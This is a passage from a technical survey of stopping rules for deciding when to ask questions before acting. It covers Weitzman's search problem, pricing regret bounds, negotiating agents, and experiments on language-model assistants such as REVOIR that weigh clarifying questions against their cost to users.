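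The proof allows for an enormous number of rounds, because with Zhang and Parkes's settings each wrong guess is guaranteed to eliminate only a cube about 0.004 wide. But the simulated parents needed only a few rounds, even when κ was 0.01.

The rule doesn't account for how likely an improvement is or how much the designer loses if a test fails. In the running example, if the agent refuses a lower offer, the designer loses the 6 it would have earned by offering 4 again. If the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse 3.5, the test is worthwhile only when more than 12 tasks remain. The designer would therefore have to raise κ as fewer tasks remain.

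The proof also assumes a myopic agent that never makes mistakes. A low-cost agent that refuses every offer below 6 can convince the designer that no improvement is possible.

### Searching among unknown payoffs

Economists who study search consider both the odds of an improvement and the cost of looking for one. In 1979 Martin Weitzman analysed a searcher who has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize, and must pay to open each one. The searcher knows the odds of each possible prize in each box and can keep only one prize.

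Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z. It is the prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening that box:

Cost of opening = average of max(prize − z, 0)

The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize found is at least as large as the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose the designer in the running example can choose among many agents and pay 0.5 to learn one agent's exact cost. An agent is worth 8 to the designer if its cost is low and 4 if it is high. The reservation value z solves 0.6 × (8 − z) = 0.5, so z is about 7.2. The designer should keep looking until it finds a low-cost agent. If each check cost 3, the reservation value would be 3.4, so the designer would accept the first agent it checked, whether that agent's cost was low or high.

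A design with a lower average payoff can be the better one to test first. Suppose design A will earn 4 or 6 with equal probability, while design B will earn 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Testing either costs 0.2. Design A has the higher average, 5 compared with 2, but design B has the higher reservation value, 9 compared with 5.6. The designer should therefore test B first, and won't need to test A if B succeeds.

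Weitzman's rule requires the prizes to be independent, so it doesn't apply to a series of bonuses offered to one agent. An agent that refuses a bonus of 4, for example, will also refuse a bonus of 3.

It also requires known odds. In 1974 Michael Rothschild considered shoppers who look for a low price without knowing how prices are distributed. For one convenient family of priors, he found that they should still buy whenever the price is low enough. In general, though, they may be right to accept a high price and reject a lower one, because they also learn from each price what others they might find.

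For example, suppose a designer is looking for an agent in an unfamiliar town, and each check costs 1. Either every agent in town is worth 4, or half are worth 5 and half are worth 8. If the first agent is worth 4, the designer knows that all the others are too, so it should stop. If the first is worth 5, the designer knows that half the agents are worth 8, so it should keep looking.

A designer that can't put odds on what it might find can set a target and stop at the first result that meets it. Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. Parents who only want their child to come home are satisficing, so they don't need to know what the best incentive would have achieved. But someone has to choose the target. The designer may search forever if the target is too high, or stop just before finding something much better if it is too low. Weitzman's reservation value is a target that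 accounts for the odds and the resources that searching uses.

### When uncertainty is low

The amount of uncertainty left can be a misleading guide to when to stop, as Regan and Boutilier's results show. They measured uncertainty by adding up the widths of all the reward ranges. When their software had proved its policies optimal, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained. Another method, which always queried the widest range, left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

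The same happened in a more realistic problem, in which the software divided computing capacity between two servers. It reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the 900 rewards.

A better version of the rule compares the information in the next answer with its cost. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it for robots that learn what people want by showing them two or more movements and asking which they prefer. They calculate the information gain as:

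Information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about it

Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to move, anywhere up to 10 metres per second. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would give an information gain close to zero, because they can't see the difference and would answer almost at random. If they could answer reliably, the question would halve the range of possible speeds.

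Information gain can still differ greatly from the value of a question. The table compares them for the former employers in the running example, who are right 80% of the time. It gives information in bits, where one bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Answers so far | Probability that the cost is low | Information in the next answer | Value of the next answer |
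|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.27 bits | 0.80 |
| "Low" | 86% | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| "High" | 27% | 0.22 bits | 0.29 |

Bıyık and colleagues state that a robot that wants to maximise information minus cost should stop asking questions if and only if every question costs more than the information it provides. Their proof uses the fact that an answer reveals less, on average, when the robot already has other answers. So if the best single question isn't worth its cost, three questions together can't be worth their combined cost.

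The proof works if the designer decides in advance how many more questions to ask, but not if it can decide after each answer. Suppose the designer has heard one "low" and pays the equivalent of 0.15 bits per answer. The next answer provides only 0.14 bits, so by this rule the designer should stop. But if it asks anyway, it has a 29% chance of hearing "high", in which case its belief returns to 60% and the following answer provides 0.27 bits. If the designer asks one more question, and a second only after hearing "high", it gains 0.22 bits on average for an average cost of 0.19.

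The loss from stopping early may be small in practice. Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the robots ended with close to the best possible total of information minus cost. But this total doesn't measure how well the robots would then perform their tasks.

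### Fixed budgets

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of questions in advance. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) offers this as one of two options for people who are tired of answering. The other is to stop at a target accuracy, but as with a confidence threshold, the right target depends on how bad a mistake would be.

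Suppose the designer in the running example must set one bonus for ten tasks. It has to buy all its answers from former employers at once, at 0.5 each, and it follows the majority answer.

| Number of answers | Value per task | Gain over ten tasks, after paying for answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 1.47 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 10.7 |

Five or seven answers are best, and both give nearly the same result. If there were only one task, the designer should buy a single answer, because three would cost 1.5 but be worth only 1.18.

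A fixed budget wastes money when the early answers agree. If the first three of five are all "low", the other two can't change the majority. A designer that buys answers one at a time and stops when the majority is certain makes the same decisions as one that always buys five, but it needs only 3.6 answers on average and spends about 0.7 less.

When the designer learns by trying out incentives, the equivalent of a fixed budget is to explore for a set number of rounds and then commit to whichever incentive looks best. *Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2008) describes the trade-off for a seller with limited stock and a limited season. The longer the seller spends learning how demand responds to prices, the less time it has to use that knowledge, but if it stops too soon, it may charge the wrong price for the rest of the season.

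A rough calculation shows how long to explore. Suppose each test round loses the designer 1 compared with the best design. After n test rounds, the design it chooses falls short by about 1/√n in every later round, which is how errors usually shrink as data accumulate. Over T rounds the total loss is about:

n + T/√n

The loss is smallest when the designer explores for (T/2)^(2/3) of the T rounds. With 1,000 rounds, it should explore for about 63 of them, or 6%. With 1,000,000, it should explore for about 6,300, or 0.6%. As the number of rounds grows, the designer should explore for more rounds but a smaller share of the total. The average loss per round is about 0.19 with 1,000 rounds and 0.019 with 1,000,000.

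### The value of knowing a demand curve

In their 2003 paper *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied how much a seller loses by not knowing what buyers will pay. The seller has unlimited copies of something, such as a song, and names a price to each buyer in turn. Each buys if the price is no higher than their value for it. The seller's regret is how much less it earns than it would have by charging every buyer the best single price, chosen with knowledge of the buyers' values.

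A price that is slightly too high loses the sale, just as the agent in the running example won't do the task if the bonus is slightly too low.

Kleinberg and Leighton considered three kinds of buyers. The table gives their results for T buyers with values between 0 and 1. The last column leaves out constant factors, so only the differences in scale are meaningful.

| Buyers | Total regret grows like | With 1,000,000 buyers |
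|---|---|---|
| All have the same value | log log T | About 3 |
| Values drawn independently from one distribution | Between √T and √(T log T) | 1,000 to 3,700 |
| Values in any order, fixed in advance by an adversary | About T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) notes that the result for identical values assumes buyers who don't exploit the seller's behaviour. The seller can achieve this result by starting at the bottom of the range of possible values and raising the price by a fixed step after every sale. After a refusal, the seller goes back one step. The value then lies between the last accepted price and the refused one, so the seller repeats the process within that range using a much smaller step.

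If the range is w wide, the next step is w². The seller makes at most 1/w sales before a refusal, each at a price at most w too low, so it loses at most 1 on these sales. It loses at most 1 more on the refusal, so it loses at most 2 per stage, however narrow the range. Once the range is narrower than 1/T, the seller can stop testing and charge the lowest price in the range, because it will then lose at most 1 in total on the remaining buyers. The range is 1/2 wide after the first stage, then 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so six stages are enough for a million buyers and seven for a million million.

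When buyers' values differ, the seller learns little about the next buyer from one refusal, so it has to try each price many times. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet, 2018) describes Kleinberg and Leighton's method for this case. The seller picks (T/log T)^(1/4) evenly spaced prices, where T is the number of buyers. For a million buyers, that is about 16 prices. It then offers each buyer the price with the highest plausible revenue, given the results so far. The revenue from a rarely tried price is uncertain, so it could plausibly be much higher than the seller's estimate, and the seller may test that price again. The seller never formally stops testing, but it tries inferior prices less and less often.

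That result requires revenue to change smoothly with price and to have a single peak. Without these conditions, regret may grow like T^(2/3). The running example doesn't meet these conditions, because the number of agents who accept jumps at 2 and at 6 and stays the same in between.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied a seller whose buyers belong to a few groups, each with its own value for the product. The seller doesn't know the number of groups or their values. It first searches for the values by repeatedly halving price ranges, offering each price to many buyers in a row, and then compares the prices it has found. If it knows there are at most two groups, its regret grows only about as fast as log T. With three groups, regret may grow like √T, even if one price is far better than the others.

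The reason is that the seller can't easily rule out a slightly better price. Suppose half of the buyers will pay 0.5, so that price earns 0.25 per buyer. A price of 0.499 would earn slightly less, unless it attracted a third, tiny group. If that group made up 0.2% of buyers, the lower price would earn about 0.2505. To tell whether 50.2% of buyers will pay it or only 50%, the seller has to try it on roughly 250,000 buyers. If the tiny group doesn't exist, each trial loses 0.0005, for a total of about 125.

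The seller can avoid most of these trials if it knows that every group is reasonably large. If every group contains at least 10% of buyers, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is impossible. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that regret then grows only slightly faster than log T, provided the best price is clearly better than the second best. A designer can therefore benefit from knowing what a better outcome could look like, even if it doesn't know whether one exists.

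These results also limit how much a designer should pay for research before it starts operating. If all the agents are alike and myopic, the designer can learn what it needs while operating and lose almost nothing, so a survey is worth very little. If the agents differ, knowing the distribution in advance may be worth an amount that grows like √T or faster. Besbes and Zeevi similarly interpret regret as the economic value of knowing the demand curve beforehand. In their model, the share of revenue that the seller loses shrinks to zero as the market grows.

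### Matching the rule to the situation

| Situation | When to stop | What the designer gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trusts its prior and pays for each question | The next question costs more than it is worth | A good average payoff | Some questions are valuable only in combination |
| It has no prior, but the answers are reliable | Minimax regret is below a tolerance | A limit on its loss, whatever the agent wants | One wrong answer invalidates the limit |
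| It tries incentives on one myopic agent | No possible objective allows an improvement of κ | A result within κ of the best that works by a safe margin | It pays to rule out very unlikely improvements |
| It chooses among unrelated agents or designs and knows the odds | The best result so far matches every remaining reservation value | The highest average payoff after search costs | The odds are wrong |
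| It only needs an acceptable result | The result meets a target | No need to estimate the best outcome | A badly chosen target |
| It will reuse the knowledge in decisions it can't foresee | Every question costs more than its information is worth | General knowledge of the agent | The information changes no decision |
| People tire quickly, or it must order all the answers at once | After a fixed number of questions | A known cost | Too many questions in easy cases, too few in hard ones |
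| It deals with many myopic agents in a row | After a share of rounds that shrinks as the total grows, or never completely | An average loss that approaches zero | Heavy losses if there are fewer agents than expected |

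## What experiments with ask-or-act rules have found

Researchers have tested several such rules on programs that must decide whether to ask a question or act on what they already know. In most of the tests, the program negotiates, shops or answers questions for a user whose preferences it only partly knows. Its position is like the designer's, except that it acts for the user instead of offering incentives. The user benefits from answering honestly, because a misunderstanding leaves them with a worse result.

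### Asking before a negotiation

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule from their home-energy example, which picks the question with the highest value after costs and stops when no question is worth its cost. They used three scenarios from a competition for negotiating programs: buying a laptop, booking a flight, and a negotiation in which each side can gain only at the other's expense. The program could make up to ten offers, and the opponent was more likely to accept deals it valued more. At first, the program had no information about what any deal was worth to its user. It could choose from 258 questions, such as whether a particular deal was worth more than 0.4, and a simulated user always answered truthfully.

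The rival programs chose their offers in the same way but differed in whether and how they asked questions. One asked none, and another was given the user's values at the start. The others asked a fixed number of questions, always choosing the one whose answer was hardest to predict.

The value-based rule did significantly better than every fixed-number rule, whatever a question cost. It also did significantly better than asking nothing when a question cost less than 6% of the best possible result. When questions were free, it nearly matched the program with full knowledge.

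The fixed-number rules required the same number of questions even when questions were expensive, so they were bound to do badly at high prices. They also lost at low prices, which is better evidence that the choice of questions matters. The value-based rule took into account only the next question, which can make a designer stop too early, but this seems to have done little harm here.

### Asking during a negotiation

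A program can also question its user between offers. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) assumes that each question reveals exactly what one deal is worth. The program must know this value before it offers or accepts the deal, so it never agrees to something worse than no deal. Choosing questions then becomes Weitzman's problem of the closed boxes, where each unknown deal is a box and asking about it opens the box.

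In one example, a program is buying software for Alice and has time for one last offer. Each question lowers the payoff by 0.2, and having no deal is worth 0.2.

| Deal | Worth to Alice | Chance that the supplier accepts | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The program should ask about A first, because A might turn out to be excellent. If A is worth more than 0.325, it should accept A. Otherwise it should ask about C and offer that. This averages about 0.35 after question costs. A simpler rule, which asks about the deal with the highest average payoff after costs, would start with C and get 0.325.

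Baarslag and Gerding compared Weitzman's rule with four simpler ones in 200 random scenarios, each with ten possible deals. Weitzman's rule did significantly better than all of them, with a clear lead when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. At a cost of about 0.65, an agent following the rule stopped asking questions and settled for no deal.

The program's priors were accurate in these simulations because the researchers drew each deal's true value from the distribution the program used. Weitzman had already proved that his rule is optimal under such conditions. So the experiment measures how much worse the simpler rules perform than his, but it doesn't test how well any of them performs with a wrong prior.

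### Learning what the other side wants

A negotiator can also benefit from knowing the other side's preferences. An offer works much like a bonus, since the other side accepts only if it gains enough. The negotiator usually can't expect honest answers about those preferences, but it can infer something about them from the other side's offers.

In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues ran 17,920 simulated negotiations to test whether modeling the opponent leads to better deals. Their program first set a target value for its own side. Among the deals close to that value, it offered the one that a model of the opponent rated highest. The researchers then replaced the model and kept everything else the same. They used seven scenarios and eight opponents, with a three-minute limit in one set of negotiations and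 a limit on the number of rounds in another.

| Model of the opponent | Average payoff with a time limit | Average payoff with a limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| Best frequency model in the timed test | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Slowest Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

The frequency model counts how often the opponent asks for each thing and how often it changes its demands. In the timed test, this model gave the program 84% of the gain from perfect knowledge. The program did worse with the Bayesian model than with no model, partly because the calculations were so slow that it completed a third fewer rounds. When calculation time did not count, the program did better with the Bayesian model than without one.

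Even perfect knowledge raised the average payoff by only 0.016, or about 2%, but the gain varied widely by scenario and opponent. It was about 0.001 in the smallest scenarios and 0.041 in the largest, which had 188,160 possible deals. It was less than 0.01 against six of the opponents, but 0.068 and 0.040 against two that conceded little. A program without a model can easily miss the few deals that such opponents would accept.

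One of these two opponents made more or less random offers. The Bayesian models treated it as conceding on a regular schedule and did worse against it than no model, while the main frequency models gained about 0.03 to 0.04.

These figures may understate what the knowledge is worth, because the program used it only to choose among deals that were equally good for itself. The program might have gained more by also using the knowledge to decide how much to demand. On the other hand, five of the eight opponents followed fixed schedules, so they could not have misled the program on purpose.

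### Assistants that put a price on each question

Dong and colleagues tested their rule for language-model assistants with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistants had four tasks:

- Guess which of 100 animals someone has in mind.
- Diagnose one of 15 illnesses, using real conversations between doctors and patients.
- Predict which of three flights a traveller will prefer, given five of their earlier choices.
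- Buy a product online after the researchers have removed details such as size or colour from the request.

The researchers compared their rule with rival assistants that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked until their confidence reached a threshold, or decided for themselves when to ask. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best ones. They report that their rule matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions.

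The table shows GPT-4.1's scores on the two guessing tasks. Each score is the total for ten animals, worth 1 point each, and one diagnosis, worth 10, minus the points deducted for questions.

| Rule | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if a question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Let the model decide | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Best fixed number | 14.40 | 8.30 |
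| Ask if the value exceeds the cost | 14.14 | 9.07 |

When the penalty for each question was small, always asking as many as allowed worked slightly better than calculating their value. But the best fixed number for the animals fell from 20 to 10 when the penalty rose, and a designer would have to find this out by trial and error. The value-based rule adjusts automatically, though somebody must still decide how much a question burdens the user and how much a correct answer is worth.

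The rule did less well when questions were expensive. With Gemini and a price of 0.05, it scored 5.01 and the best rival scored 3.65. At 0.1, it scored 1.38 and the best rival scored 2.28. At 0.2, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

A rule that correctly estimated the value of each question would do at least as well on average as never asking, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for illnesses. A designer could allow for these errors by asking only when a question's estimated value exceeds its cost by some margin.

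### When the user can correct a mistake

Dong and colleagues' assistants had only one chance to give a final answer. In practice, a user who gets the wrong answer can often say so, and the assistant can try again. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a method called REVOIR.

The main test of REVOIR uses ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. REVOIR lists five possible meanings and estimates how likely each one is. It drafts an answer and five clarifying questions, and predicts how a user with each meaning in mind would respond. It asks the best question if this is likely to improve the final result by more than a penalty for the user's extra reading and writing. Messages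 up to a set number of words carry no penalty.

A language model played the user, and another automatic judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the first answer was final, while in the other the user could correct it. These are the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a generous word allowance:

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
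|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, allowing for cost | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Let the model decide | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked only 2.6 questions and needed 1.3 corrections. With the other methods, the user had to step in more often than before.

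Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that the user means the 1947 film. If it asks first, the user always has to reply, whereas if it answers immediately, the user has to write a correction only 40% of the time. Answering first is less trouble for the user unless a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as a reply. This comparison wouldn't apply to an assistant about to delete files or buy a non-refundable ticket.

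The scores in the table are close together, so REVOIR's main advantage with this model was that it bothered the user less. Its first few questions also raised its score the most. With a smaller word allowance and no corrections, it asked 1.9 questions on average and scored 0.537, against 0.495 for a model that answered immediately, a gain of about 0.02 per question. Going from 1.9 questions to 5.6 added only about 0.004 per question.

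With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than the same models did when they decided on their own whether to ask. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort didn't close the gap. Above low effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and irregularly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer without checking whether they have understood the question. All the models tested were small or medium-sized, so the largest ones may behave differently.

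Asking less isn't always a mistake, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered an ambiguous question by covering several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed four productions and their actors. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers. Hedging in this way works well when the user can pick out the relevant part, but an assistant can't do it if it has to book one flight.

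### Preferences in the kitchen

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR as a simulated household assistant that prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After seeing examples of other users, it satisfied 59% of preferences for familiar types of user and 56% for unfamiliar types. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

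REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. It was probably better at using the answers, and it had the examples to learn from. Asking fewer questions can't explain the gain, since an assistant can ignore answers it doesn't need. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, but with about an eleventh of the questions.

### Simulated users and real people

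Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. If real users are this lenient, they will make fewer corrections than simulated users do, and answering first is even more attractive than the simulations suggest.

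The same people compared pairs of answers. In 41 of the 57 comparisons where they preferred one answer, that answer also had the better automatic score, so a difference of a hundredth of a point between methods is only weak evidence that one is better.

These checks don't show how much the questions would annoy someone trying to get something done. The researchers always chose the number or formula that set the penalty for asking a question. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, that good scores in offline tests are not enough to predict whether an assistant will benefit people in use.

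The tests provide even less evidence about agents with a reason to lie. The least cooperative user replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR performed well despite this, but such replies only withhold information. In the earlier experiments, human attackers did gain by outwitting the defender, but the defender learned from their attacks and never asked them anything.

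An ask-or-act rule can hurt a designer who wrongly assumes the agent is honest. In the running example, a designer who trusts the agent to state its cost truthfully will pay up to 1.6 for the answer. But a low-cost agent will claim a high cost, so the designer will always offer 6. It will then average 0.8 less than if it hadn't asked, even before subtracting what it paid for the answer.
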